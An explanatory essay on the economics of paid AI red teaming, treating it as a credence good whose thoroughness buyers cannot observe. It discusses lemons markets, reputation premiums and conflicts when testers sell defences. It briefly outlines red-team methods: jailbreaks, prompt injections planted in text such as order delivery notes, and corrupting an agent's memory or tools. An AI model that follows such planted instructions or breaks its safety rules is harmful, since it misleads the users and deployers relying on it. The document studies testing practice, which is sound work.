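# Paid AI red teaming as a credence good: can a buyer get thorough testing it cannot observe?

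## What a red-team buyer pays for and cannot see

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The term came to AI from computer security, which had taken it from military war games, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). Many companies red-team with their own staff. Many also pay an outside firm or organisation, the tester, for an engagement, which is one job with an agreed scope, budget and report. The buyer is the company that commissions the engagement, usually the system's developer or deployer. The report users are customers, insurers, investors and regulators who may rely on the report later without having paid for it.

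A red-team buyer pays for a search for flaws, and a search that finds none leaves the buyer little to examine. Even a buyer who receives a short list of minor findings often cannot tell whether the system is sound or the search was lazy. Economists call a product or service a credence good when the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after receiving it. They have studied such goods since the 1970s, mostly in car repair and medicine. Whether reputation, legal liability, disclosure or more expert customers can keep sellers honest is still disputed.

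### One engagement, from scope to report

Suppose a retailer hires a tester for a customer-service agent it wants to release. The agent is a language model that chats with shoppers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Published guides agree fairly well on what happens next. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) divides the work into fifteen steps. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, uses eight phases in a manual from its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project.

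Five of the fifteen Japanese steps come before anyone designs an attack. The retailer decides to go ahead, finds a budget and signs a contract. It then agrees with the tester on which harms and languages to test, whether to include the refund tool, whom to call if something dangerous turns up, and how much access the tester gets. A tester with only the public chat window sees what a shopper sees, while one with the agent's hidden instructions, source code and logs can look for weak points directly. Scope also limits what even a diligent tester can find. If the contract covers only the chat, the tester will not discover a refund sent to the wrong account. According to CSET, most exercises examine a model in isolation because testers' time is limited, although many of the harms people worry about arise in the larger system around it.

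NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the OWASP manual, describes a tester who first identifies the system, for instance by inferring the underlying model from how it refuses unsafe requests, and then maps every point where an outsider can reach or influence it. The tester then tries attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text the system will read, such as the delivery note on an order. If the system is an agent, the tester also checks whether an attack can persist beyond a single chat by corrupting the agent's memory or tools. People can do all this by hand, with automated tools or with other AI agents.

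Repetition matters more in AI red teaming than in ordinary software testing because the same prompt can succeed today and fail tomorrow. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, a 2025 article from a research firm that advises technology buyers, therefore recommends running each prompt many times and reporting risk as a probability. Suppose an attack works on 2% of attempts, independently each time. Two testers can both truthfully report that they tried it, but one who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing it, while one who tries it 100 times has about a 13% chance (0.98^100).

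Someone must then judge the outputs. A refund above the shop's limit is plainly a failure, but a rude joke or a partial answer to a dangerous question is harder to classify. CSET notes that the field has no settled view of what it means to "break" a model. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, which depends on who judged them and how strictly. A tester with thousands of transcripts will normally use software to sort them first, so a careless sorting rule can make the tester miss a real failure, just as an incomplete search can.

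In the Japanese guide, stakeholders review the tester's results before the final report, and a repair plan and follow-up come after it. The guide also asks for records to be kept during the attacks. Unless the contract requires the tester to hand those records over, the retailer gets a report on what broke, with little information about the hours spent, the attacks abandoned halfway or the parts of the system nobody tested. The missing information describes the search effort (skilled hours, attempts, computing and access) and the coverage (the share of the system's functions, harms and kinds of attack that the search reached), which are most of what the retailer paid for.

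### Buyers, sellers and prices

Two groups buy AI red teaming. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, want to know about dangers in the model itself, including whether it would help users with chemical or biological weapons. Firms that deploy AI products worry about data leaks, embarrassing answers and unauthorised actions. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, from February 2026, puts most corporate deployments in a simple category that covers chatbots, internal assistants and systems that answer from company documents. A growing number are agents that call tools and keep memory, and testing those takes different skills.

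The sellers are more mixed. Established security companies that already break into networks on request now test AI systems too; CrowdStrike sells this as *AI Red Team Services*. Software vendors sell platforms that send prompts to a system automatically and continuously. Other red teaming uses crowdworkers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts published manual exercises by who took part, from professional red-teamers and subject specialists to crowdworkers, and by size, from under 100 people to 1,000 or more. Its crowdworker exercises include one by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit. Outsourcing firms also test systems that other companies have built. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of such firms described the job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while a risk-management expert likened red teaming to content moderation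 done in advance. A buyer who orders "red teaming" could therefore get quite different work depending on the seller.

Nobody seems to have a good count of suppliers. Gartner's *AI Security Testing Reviews and Ratings*, a page of user reviews, listed 17 products in June 2026. The page covers software, so it leaves out consultancies, crowd organisers and nonprofits. Six of the 17 products had no ratings. Two had descriptions unrelated to AI security testing, one of automated cryptocurrency trading and the other of security for blockchain applications.

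Forrester told buyers in 2025 to expect to pay from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack, meaning the model and the software and infrastructure around it. The price depends on scope, scale and method. At a hypothetical rate of $250 an hour, with no other costs, that range would buy 100 to 800 hours of work. These figures are for business applications, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier laboratory pays for months of specialist work on a new model. Price is also a poor guide to quality, because a high quote may reflect either a large search for flaws or a modest one with a high profit margin.

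Help Net Security reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a system behaves in real use or can only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP wrote its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* partly to help buyers tell the difference. Penetration testing (paid break-ins to computer networks) has drawn the same complaint. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the security researcher Haroon Meer described it in 2012 as a market for lemons, where buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad pay an average price and so drive the good ones out.

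### Search, experience and credence goods

Phillip Nelson (1970) classified goods by when the buyer learns their quality, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added the credence good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives examples of each type. Clothes are search goods because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good because the drinker learns its quality after opening the bottle. Car repair is a credence good because the driver may never learn whether the mechanic did the right job.

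An engagement contains some of each. The retailer can check a tester's credentials and read a sample report before signing. If the tester reports a flaw, the retailer can check it by rerunning the attack and seeing whether the refund goes through. It has no such check for the part of the search that found nothing.

Dulleck and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "credence good" in the economics literature. In the repair sense, the customer does not know what he needs but does observe the result. A driver can tell whether his car runs after a repair, but if it does, he cannot tell whether it needed the new engine he paid for or only an adjustment. In the organic-food sense, the customer knows what she wants but observes neither what she got nor any benefit from it, since organic eggs taste the same as other eggs. Their other examples are tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods and electricity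 from low-emission plants, where the buyer pays for the production method.

Red teaming has features of both. As with a car repair, the retailer does not know how much work it needs, because that depends on flaws nobody has found yet. An agent that issues refunds probably needs a deeper search than a chatbot that recites opening hours, but the retailer relies on the expert selling the search to judge how much deeper. But a bad repair usually becomes obvious within days, whereas a missed flaw may go unused for years, or an attacker may exploit it without the retailer noticing. Red teaming also has no clear point at which the search is sufficient. Once a car runs, a bigger repair adds nothing, but another week of attacks might always find another flaw.

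In that respect the purchase looks more like the eggs. A retailer that orders 300 hours of expert attack on every tool its agent can call has specified exactly what it wants, but it receives a report that a tester could have produced in 30 hours. *AI Certification* (2021) uses the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot identify without inside information, such as whether an AI system was rigorously tested before deployment. In the paper, the outsiders are the AI company's customers. In a paid engagement, the AI company is also an outsider because it cannot see how the tester spends the time.

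Red teaming also differs from a garage's work in a way that affects how far the standard theory applies. A mechanic diagnoses in order to repair, whereas a red-team buyer pays for the diagnosis itself and usually leaves the repairs to its own engineers. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) set aside the possibility that the expert skimps on diagnosis where nobody can see it, because they regard that problem as less specific to credence goods, and they point to other work that treats it.

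### Three ways to cheat the buyer

Economists distinguish three kinds of misconduct by sellers of credence goods. Undertreatment means providing less than the customer needs. A tester undertreats by searching less thoroughly than the system's risk requires, for example by running a stock list of jailbreaks against the retailer's agent and never trying to trick it into issuing a refund. Overtreatment means providing more than is useful, at a cost above the benefit, such as a full-stack assessment for the chatbot that gives opening hours. Overcharging means billing for work not done, as when an invoice lists two weeks of manual attacks by senior staff but an automated tool did the job overnight.

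Which of these a dishonest seller chooses depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use the example of a garage. If the driver pays only when the car runs but cannot see the repair, the mechanic does the small job and bills for the large one. If the driver can see the replaced parts, the mechanic cannot do this and may do unnecessary work instead. The usual red-team buyer does not watch the work and cannot withhold payment until the system proves safe. A dishonest tester therefore profits most by searching briefly and billing for a long search, which is both undertreatment and overcharging. Needless testing takes real hours, so it should tempt mainly testers whose buyers can verify the hours but not the need for them.

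A tester could also exaggerate the problems it finds. Ke, Hui and Yue (2013), in *Information security as a credence good*, warned that companies that run other firms' security for a fee may misrepresent a client's risks because the client lacks the expertise to diagnose them. A tester who also sells the remedy could inflate a minor finding for the same reason.

A search can be shallow without being fraudulent. A buyer may knowingly order the small $25,000 service, and Forrester observes that the infrastructure around the model often goes untested because of cost. The system is then as undertested as it would be under fraud, but the tester has delivered what it promised.

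### What a clean report can mean

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. A buyer would therefore read "no serious flaws found" if the system were sound, but also if the tester had stopped early, judged the outputs too leniently, or worked hard on the wrong things. A separate CSET essay illustrates the last problem with a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks are useful for testing the building but get in the way when the team is trying to talk employees into a mistake. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may come away with a false sense of security.

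An example with invented numbers shows how much a clean report is worth. Suppose half of all systems contain a serious flaw, which a thorough tester finds 80% of the time and a shallow tester 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If thorough testers examine 100 systems, 60 come back clean, of which 10 are flawed, so a clean report leaves a 1 in 6 chance of a serious flaw. If shallow testers examine another 100, 90 come back clean, of which 40 are flawed. That chance is 44%, only slightly better than the 50% the buyer started with. If half the testers are shallow and the buyer can't tell which, the two groups' results combine into 150 clean reports with 50 flawed systems among them, a chance of 1 in 3. A thorough tester's clean report then lowers the buyer's estimate of the risk by only half as much as it would if the buyer knew the testing was thorough. Shallow testers also wrote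 90 of the 150 clean reports, so receiving one should raise the buyer's estimate that the tester was shallow from 50% to 60%.

Real buyers don't have such percentages. CSET would like the field to reach the point where someone can claim that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming, and a worry that some of it is done for show.

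The buyer still knows more than the people who use the report. The retailer negotiated the scope, knows what it paid, can question the testers and could have asked for their logs. Outsiders seldom have this access. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews with 22 practitioners partly because industrial red teaming so often happens in proprietary or confidential settings that researchers cannot observe. CSET allows that companies have decent reasons for secrecy, since details of a test can expose proprietary data or help an attacker. Yet a good part of the demand comes from outside the buyer. Forrester tells security chiefs that customers want safety reports and regulators demand governance. Closing the knowledge gap between tester and buyer need not close the one between buyer and report user. The retailer knows that it left the refund tool out of scope,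 but an insurer that reads only a two-page summary may not.

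## The view that cheap testing drives out thorough testing

If buyers cannot tell thorough testing from shallow testing, they have no reason to pay extra for it, and thorough testers may lose money. This pessimistic view of red teaming comes from economic theory about used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) tried to explain why a car that has just left the showroom sells for so much less than a new one. He argued that an owner learns over time whether the car is good or a "lemon" (a bad car), but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

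In one version of the model, this continues until nobody trades. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will buy at any price. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of the people who get cheated and the honest business it drives out.

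Computer security researchers took up the argument because software buyers have the same trouble. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), wrote that insecure software dominates the market because most users cannot distinguish it from secure software, so developers earn nothing for making it safer. In *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied the idea to security products. He described the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. The website Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature and did not even encrypt the data. Schneier admitted that he could not tell whether a rival company's encrypted stick was any better.

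According to Schneier, buyers who can't judge a product's security choose by qualities they can judge. A hundred or more firewall products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the few winners were the easiest to set up and the least annoying. Reviewers compared firewalls by packets per second because that was easy to measure. Buyers of AI red teaming could likewise compare tests by the number of prompts sent, even if those prompts reach little of the system.

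These accounts are plausible, but they are mostly argument and anecdote. Neither Schneier nor Anderson and Moore counted how many good products or sellers left a market.

John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, raised an early version of this worry about AI in February 2024. According to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, he argued that clear auditing standards could prevent a race to the bottom in which companies hire the cheapest outside auditor to check off requirements. He proposed criteria and a path to certification for auditors. His concern only partly overlaps with Akerlof's. Akerlof's buyers want quality and would pay for it if they could recognise it, whereas a company that only wants to check off a requirement may accept a shallow test.

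### Two ways for thorough testing to disappear

Some invented numbers show how this could happen in red teaming. Suppose a thorough engagement costs the tester $120,000 and is worth $200,000 to the buyer, while a shallow one costs $20,000 and is worth $40,000. Thorough work creates $80,000 of value above its cost and shallow work only $20,000, so both sides would gain if testers did thorough work and buyers could recognise it. Buyers cannot, but they do know the share of testers who are thorough, s. The most they will pay, in thousands of dollars, is the average value of an engagement:

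200s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 160s

The table gives the results if testers can charge that maximum. All amounts are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Share of testers who are thorough | Most a buyer will pay | Profit on a thorough job | Profit on a shallow job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 80 | 180 |
| 75% | 160 | 40 | 140 |
| 50% | 120 | 0 | 100 |
| 40% | 104 | −16 | 84 |
| 0% | 40 | −80 | 20 |

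Thorough testers break even when they make up half the market. Below that they lose money and leave, after which buyers correctly expect shallow work and pay at most $40,000. This is adverse selection, in which good sellers leave because buyers cannot see their quality and so do not pay more for it. One half is the lowest possible threshold, because it assumes that thorough testers capture the whole value of the job. If buyers insist on keeping $20,000 of that value, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

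A thorough tester can't set itself apart by quoting a higher price, because a shallow tester can quote the same. A buyer learns more from a very low quote, since nobody can do $120,000 of work for $60,000. Shallow testers therefore do best to match thorough testers' prices while thorough testers remain in the market. Shallow testing costs less to produce, but it can drive out thorough testing without being sold at a lower price.

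The adverse selection argument relies on some testers being thorough by nature and others not. But even if every tester starts out thorough, one who is paid $200,000 and secretly does the shallow job saves $100,000 and earns $180,000 rather than $80,000. This is moral hazard, the temptation to do less than the buyer paid for when the buyer cannot observe the effort. The saving is the same in every row of the table because it is the difference between the two costs.

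Testers would each earn $80,000 a job if they all tested thoroughly, but only $20,000 if they all did shallow work and buyers worked this out. But a single tester has little influence on what buyers expect. In a market of 50 equal-sized testers, one who switches to shallow work lowers the average value of an engagement by $3,200. Even if buyers notice immediately, that tester loses $3,200 a job through the lower price and saves $100,000 in costs. Akerlof similarly argued that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers.

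Anderson and Moore give an example of moral hazard from banking. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among British bank staff, who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

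The distinction affects what a buyer can do. Paying more can keep thorough testers in business, but it does not remove the $100,000 temptation. Checking credentials can exclude a firm that has only a stock list of jailbreaks, but it cannot stop a capable firm from giving the job to two junior employees for a week. To address moral hazard, the buyer must observe the work or make the tester worse off for doing shallow work.

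Adverse selection and moral hazard probably both exist in red teaming. Moral hazard is the closer fit, because the quality of an engagement depends largely on what the tester does after signing, while a used car's quality is mostly settled before the sale. But skill is harder to change from one job to the next, and a vendor that can only run packaged prompts will do shallow work even if it is honest. The two problems can also reinforce each other. If 51 of 100 initially thorough testers switch to shallow work, the price falls to $118,400 and the other 49 start losing money on every job.

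The lemons model also assumes that buyers know the average quality of what they are buying. Car buyers can learn it from experience because a lemon soon breaks down, but red-team buyers may not, because a missed flaw can stay hidden for years. Suppose they believe that 80% of testers are thorough when only 30% are. They will pay up to $168,000 for engagements worth $88,000 on average. Thorough testers can still cover their costs and have no reason to leave, so the market survives even though most of the work is shallow and buyers unknowingly lose up to $80,000 a job on average. A busy market with high prices is therefore weak evidence that the testing is good.

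### When the tester does not know either

In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of what they sell, but Grigg (2008) argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security often don't. He thought recent writers on information security were wrong to conclude that sellers know the quality just because buyers don't. He classified markets by who knows the quality. If both sides know it, the market can work efficiently. If only the seller knows, it is a market for lemons. If only the buyer knows, Grigg calls it a market for "limes". Insurance is an example when applicants understand their own risks better than the insurer does. If neither side knows, it is a market for silver bullets, a software engineering term for products that people promote as effective without good grounds.

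His main example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would not prove that either, because the owner could not be sure that the burglar was competent, unbiased, honest and representative of other burglars. Real burglars also look for whatever gap the test missed. A buyer of red teaming is in much the same position as the owner who hires the burglar.

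Grigg thought that when nobody knows what works, people choose what will help them avoid blame. After a break-in, bad publicity can cost a company more than the theft, and its competitors will point to any precaution it failed to take. Suppose three companies each use a different security product. Each can protect itself from criticism by buying the other two products as well, so all three end up with the same set, which they call best practice. A company that proposes a better product then meets resistance, because all the others would have to pay for it too. The companies keep the set because everyone else has it, whether or not it stops attacks.

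By this reasoning, the retailer would order the same tests as its competitors. After a failure, it could point to a report that covers a well-known list of attacks. Two weeks spent attacking the refund tool might find more problems, but would protect the retailer less from blame if it had skipped an item on the list.

Even people Grigg disagrees with offer some support for his premise. Anderson and Moore wrote that in many cases "even the vendor does not know" how secure its software is. In the Axios article, Nicola Morini Bianzino, EY's global chief technology officer, expected AI audits to look more like risk management than a certifying mark. He said of certification, "I don't know technically how we would do that." EY was among the large accounting firms that saw AI auditing as a business opportunity.

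Direct evidence that sellers are ignorant is harder to find. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog Financial Cryptography, returned to the argument and discussed research that Microsoft and the security company RSA had commissioned from Forrester. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The post acknowledged that this finding does not distinguish between the two theories. The finding suggests that buyers are poorly informed, which Akerlof's followers and Grigg both accept.

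A red teamer knows whether it worked 300 hours or 30, so the hidden-effort problem remains. But it doesn't know which flaws it missed, or whether its attacks resemble those that criminals will use next year. In the invented example, an honest firm could spend $120,000 on outdated attacks and deliver testing worth $40,000 while believing it was worth $200,000. Grigg's theory therefore weakens the adverse-selection argument more than the moral-hazard one, because good testers who can't tell that they are good have no special reason to leave the market.

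It also changes which remedies look promising. Even an honest seller that discloses its hours can't disclose a quality it has never measured. A certificate for following best practice could make matters worse by rewarding everyone for running the same tests. Grigg preferred better measurement, more experimentation and more sharing of information about breaches. He cited a California law that made companies notify people when their identity data had leaked, which revealed breaches that companies had previously hushed up. He thought even a shift from a market for silver bullets to a market for lemons would be progress, because at least one side would then know something.

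### Testers that also sell the protection

When a buyer cannot judge the quality of testing, a tester can report too many alarming findings as well as too few. Shostack, writing about how customers might judge software, observed that a mechanic who inspects a used car "may see your lemon as his paycheque". A red-team tester has the same incentive if it also sells filters, monitoring or other defences for AI systems.

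Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester makes $20,000 on a shallow engagement and would make $150,000 by selling the buyer a filter for its AI agent. If an alarming report raises the chance of that sale by 20 percentage points, it adds $30,000 to the tester's expected profit, more than the profit on the test. The tester can write such a report without inventing any findings, because the severity of a finding is a matter of judgment, and a rude joke can be described as a severe brand risk.

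This conflict partly offsets the temptation to do nothing, because it gives the tester a reason to find something. But a handful of easy jailbreaks may be enough to sell the filter, and the tester gains little from finding flaws the filter cannot block, such as a refund tool with excessive permissions. The conflict therefore gives the tester no reason to search widely, and the buyer could receive a frightening report from a shallow search.

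Once the buyer has installed the filter, the tester's incentive reverses. A serious flaw found in next year's engagement would be partly a failure of the tester's own product, while a clean report helps the tester renew the subscription. The buyer's test results might therefore improve after the purchase even if the system is no safer.

Anderson and Moore described a related conflict in 2006. Two security firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, bought information about undiscovered software flaws and gave it to their subscribers and the software's maker at the same time, so subscribers could protect themselves before anyone else. Such a firm could make its subscription more valuable by leaking flaws that harmed non-subscribers.

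Several recent acquisitions have put AI testing and AI defence under the same owner:

- **Protect AI.** Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large security company, announced in April 2025 that it would buy the firm. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* later confirmed the completed deal, which brings red teaming together with runtime protection, meaning defences that operate while an AI system is in use.
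- **Lakera.** Check Point (2025), another security company, agreed to buy this Zurich and San Francisco firm in September 2025. Lakera already sold both red teaming and runtime protection. The trade report *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* confirms that the sale went through.
- **Promptfoo.** OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was buying this maker of red-teaming software, subject to the usual closing conditions. It said that over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools.
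- **Dreadnode.** CrowdStrike announced in November 2026 that it would buy this firm, which attacks AI models and agents before release. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) gives a reported price of about $95 million and expects the deal to close by the end of January 2027.

The Dreadnode deal shows the link between diagnosis and remedy most clearly. According to The Vanguard USA, Dreadnode's platform will feed policy recommendations into Falcon Guardian, a CrowdStrike product that can halt a misbehaving agent. Customers may well benefit, since flaws reported directly to the people who can block them should get fixed sooner, but the same company will judge how serious a flaw is and sell the product that blocks it.

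OpenAI has a different conflict because it also makes the models. It plans to build Promptfoo's automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. A customer who tests an agent there will rely on OpenAI's tool to find faults in a system that runs on OpenAI's platform, and OpenAI could lose business if the results are bad. One safeguard is Promptfoo's widely used open-source version, which OpenAI says it will keep developing. Outsiders can inspect that code and run the tests themselves.

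Bundling could also push prices down further, because a company that earns its profit from a defence product can afford to offer testing below cost, which an independent tester with $120,000 of expenses cannot do. None of these announcements is evidence that an acquired firm has exaggerated or hidden a finding, or that independent testers are closing. Deals involving AI companies are also a small share of the security industry's total. Kovacs reports that 13 of the 426 mergers and acquisitions SecurityWeek tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

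### What the pessimistic case leaves out

The worked example ends badly partly because each tester sells only one engagement and no buyer remembers or tells anyone how it went, so testers have no future sales to protect. John Neystadt, commenting on Schneier's essay, objected that this describes a person selling a used car but not a technology company, which hopes to sell its customers the next version too. Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, quoted another mailing-list poster who thought that security products are not much like used cars, because each used car is unique.

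The poster's objection is stronger for automated testing tools than for red-teaming engagements. A tool's customers all get much the same product, so one competent reviewer can expose a bad one for everyone, as Tweakers.net did with the Secustick. Engagements, like used cars, vary more. Their quality depends on who did the work that month and on which system, so another buyer's good experience is only a rough guide.

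The example also leaves out liability and inspection. In it, the tester pays nothing if an attacker later exploits a flaw it missed, and the buyer neither examines the logs nor hires another expert to check the work. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences among the ways of coping with hidden quality in real markets. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future.

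Such measures would deter shallow searches in the invented example only if the expected penalty exceeded the $100,000 the tester saves on each job. If only one shallow search in ten were detected, the penalty for that one would have to exceed $1 million.

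## The view that reputation and repeat business keep testers thorough

A tester that saves $100,000 by skimping on a job may lose more than that if the buyer finds out and takes its future business elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat alone is enough to prevent cheating. They imagined a market without courts, in which customers can punish a cheating seller only by never buying from it again.

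Klein and Leffler assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a seller who cheats one of them loses them all. They found that sellers would still cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only just covers their costs and they give up nothing of value when customers leave. Customers therefore have to pay more than good work costs on every job, so that the seller has future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler likened this premium to "protection money" and the seller's reputation to collateral. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that good products must sell above cost when buyers cannot see quality before they purchase.

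### How large the premium must be

Suppose a buyer hires the same tester once a year unless it catches the tester skimping. Let m be the tester's profit on an honest job and s the amount it saves by doing a shallow one. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the buyer notices a shallow search and traces it to the tester before the next job. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar of profit on the next job. It is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the relationship may end for other reasons.

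An honest tester earns m on this job and on every later one, which is worth

m + dm + d²m + … = m/(1 − d)

The later jobs alone are worth dm/(1 − d). A tester that skimps gains s now and loses those later jobs with probability q, so honesty pays when

q × dm/(1 − d) ≥ s, or m ≥ s(1 − d)/(dq)

Planning to skimp on several jobs in a row does not change the condition, because the tester faces the same choice each time. Shapiro's earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), contains an equivalent formula, in which the premium is the saving from skimping times the interest rate between jobs, divided by the chance that buyers observe the true quality.

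In the invented example, s is $100,000 and d is set at 0.9. If buyers detect half of all shallow searches (q = 0.5), the tester needs a profit of about $22,000 a job. Thorough work costs $120,000, so the price is about $142,000, and the buyer still gains because the work is worth $200,000 to it. If buyers detect only 5%, the tester needs a profit of about $222,000, which raises the price to $342,000, more than the work is worth to the buyer. The arrangement fails once q falls below about 14%, because the required profit then exceeds the $80,000 difference between the work's value and its cost.

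The limit may be tighter, because a buyer that knowingly orders a shallow test at its $20,000 cost already gains $20,000, and so would pay at most $180,000 for a thorough one. That would raise the minimum q to about 19%. Klein and Leffler allowed for this case, in which some price is high enough to guarantee quality but buyers prefer the basic product.

The argument also gives buyers a reason to distrust some low quotes. If skimping has a 50% chance of being detected, a tester that charges $130,000 covers its costs but would earn more by skimping. A buyer who bargains the price down to that level removes the tester's reason to be honest. But a high price does not prove good work, because, as Klein and Leffler acknowledged, an expensive firm may only be inefficient.

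Established testers could look very profitable under this arrangement even if they are not very profitable over their whole lives. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has no reputation and must at first sell at the price of the most basic product. If detection is certain, a new tester in the example does work that costs it $120,000 for $20,000, losing $100,000 on its first job. It then earns a premium of about $11,000 on each later job, and the present value of those premiums at the start is exactly $100,000. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises AI laboratories to build a set of trusted auditors by sharing access in stages, which would let newcomers prove themselves more cheaply.

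A known final job is a problem for any such scheme. The tester has no later work to lose, so it skimps, and the buyer expects it to. The tester then has no reason to be thorough on the job before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Klein and Leffler noted that this happens only if customers know a date after which the firm will not operate. If they know only that it will close some day, the premium can still work.

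### Frequent and occasional buyers

The interval between jobs greatly affects the result. The table is based on the same invented costs, an annual discount factor of 0.9, and the assumption that any detection happens before the next job.

| Time between jobs | Premium needed if q is 50% | Premium needed if q is 5% | Lowest q at which any price works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $5,300 | $53,400 | 3% |
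| One year | $22,200 | $222,200 | 14% |
| Three years | $74,300 | $743,500 | 46% |

Frontier laboratories are close to the top row. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, from November 2026, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single issue. Laboratories also use the same testers repeatedly. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, says its work has influenced the testing of several OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. There are few such buyers, so they can tell each other about their experiences with testers. Laboratories also often name outside testers in system cards, the documents they publish about new models, which gives testers a public reputation to protect.

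Frequent jobs help less if flaws take a long time to surface. Suppose buyers always discover shallow work, but only after two years. The tester can then skimp on every job in the meantime, and the premium it needs to stay thorough is about $23,500 a job whether the jobs come yearly or quarterly. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argued that reputation works only imperfectly because of this kind of delay.

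The retailer with the refund agent is nearer the bottom row. It may order one engagement and not need another for years, if ever. The tester therefore has little repeat business to lose, so reputation will keep it thorough only if it fears that other buyers will hear about poor work. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where customers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. He found that good firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But the retailer has to notice that the testing was poor and be free to say so. If the report is confidential, other retailers learn little from it.

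### Large testers and important clients

A tester with many clients risks more by cheating one of them. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) made this argument about financial auditors. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains how it follows from the way auditors win business. An auditor bids below cost for the first year because it expects to learn the client's affairs and recover the loss later. It loses those later profits if the client leaves, which gives the client power over it. But if the auditor distorts its report to please that client and others find out, it can lose the profits from all its clients. Those combined profits act as a bond for honest reporting, and the bond is bigger for a large firm.

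The same reasoning applies to testers. Suppose a tester has N equally valuable clients, and one threatens to leave unless the tester softens a report. The tester loses that client if it refuses, but loses all N if it agrees and the others find out. It is therefore better off agreeing whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/N. That threshold is 5% for a tester with 20 clients and 25% for one that works for only four laboratories.

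This complicates the case for reputation in frontier testing. When there are few buyers, news about a tester spreads among them more easily, but the tester also has more reason to avoid offending any one of them. The prospect of repeat business can lead a tester to search thoroughly and still make it reluctant to publish what it finds.

Evidence from accounting is fairly encouraging about this conflict. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied local offices of the five biggest American audit firms. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the client sales the firm audited nationally, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales its local office audited. Among 2,439 companies showing signs of financial trouble, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive a public warning that they might not survive, the opposite of what we would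 expect if dependence made auditors lenient. Reynolds and Francis attributed this to auditors protecting their reputations. They also noted that a failed audit of a large client brings bigger lawsuits, so reputation may not fully explain the result.

DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. Simunic and Stein thought her link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovery was very vague. A large tester has more to lose by hiding a flaw it has found, but this gives it less reason to look for flaws than to report them if nobody will know that it didn't look.

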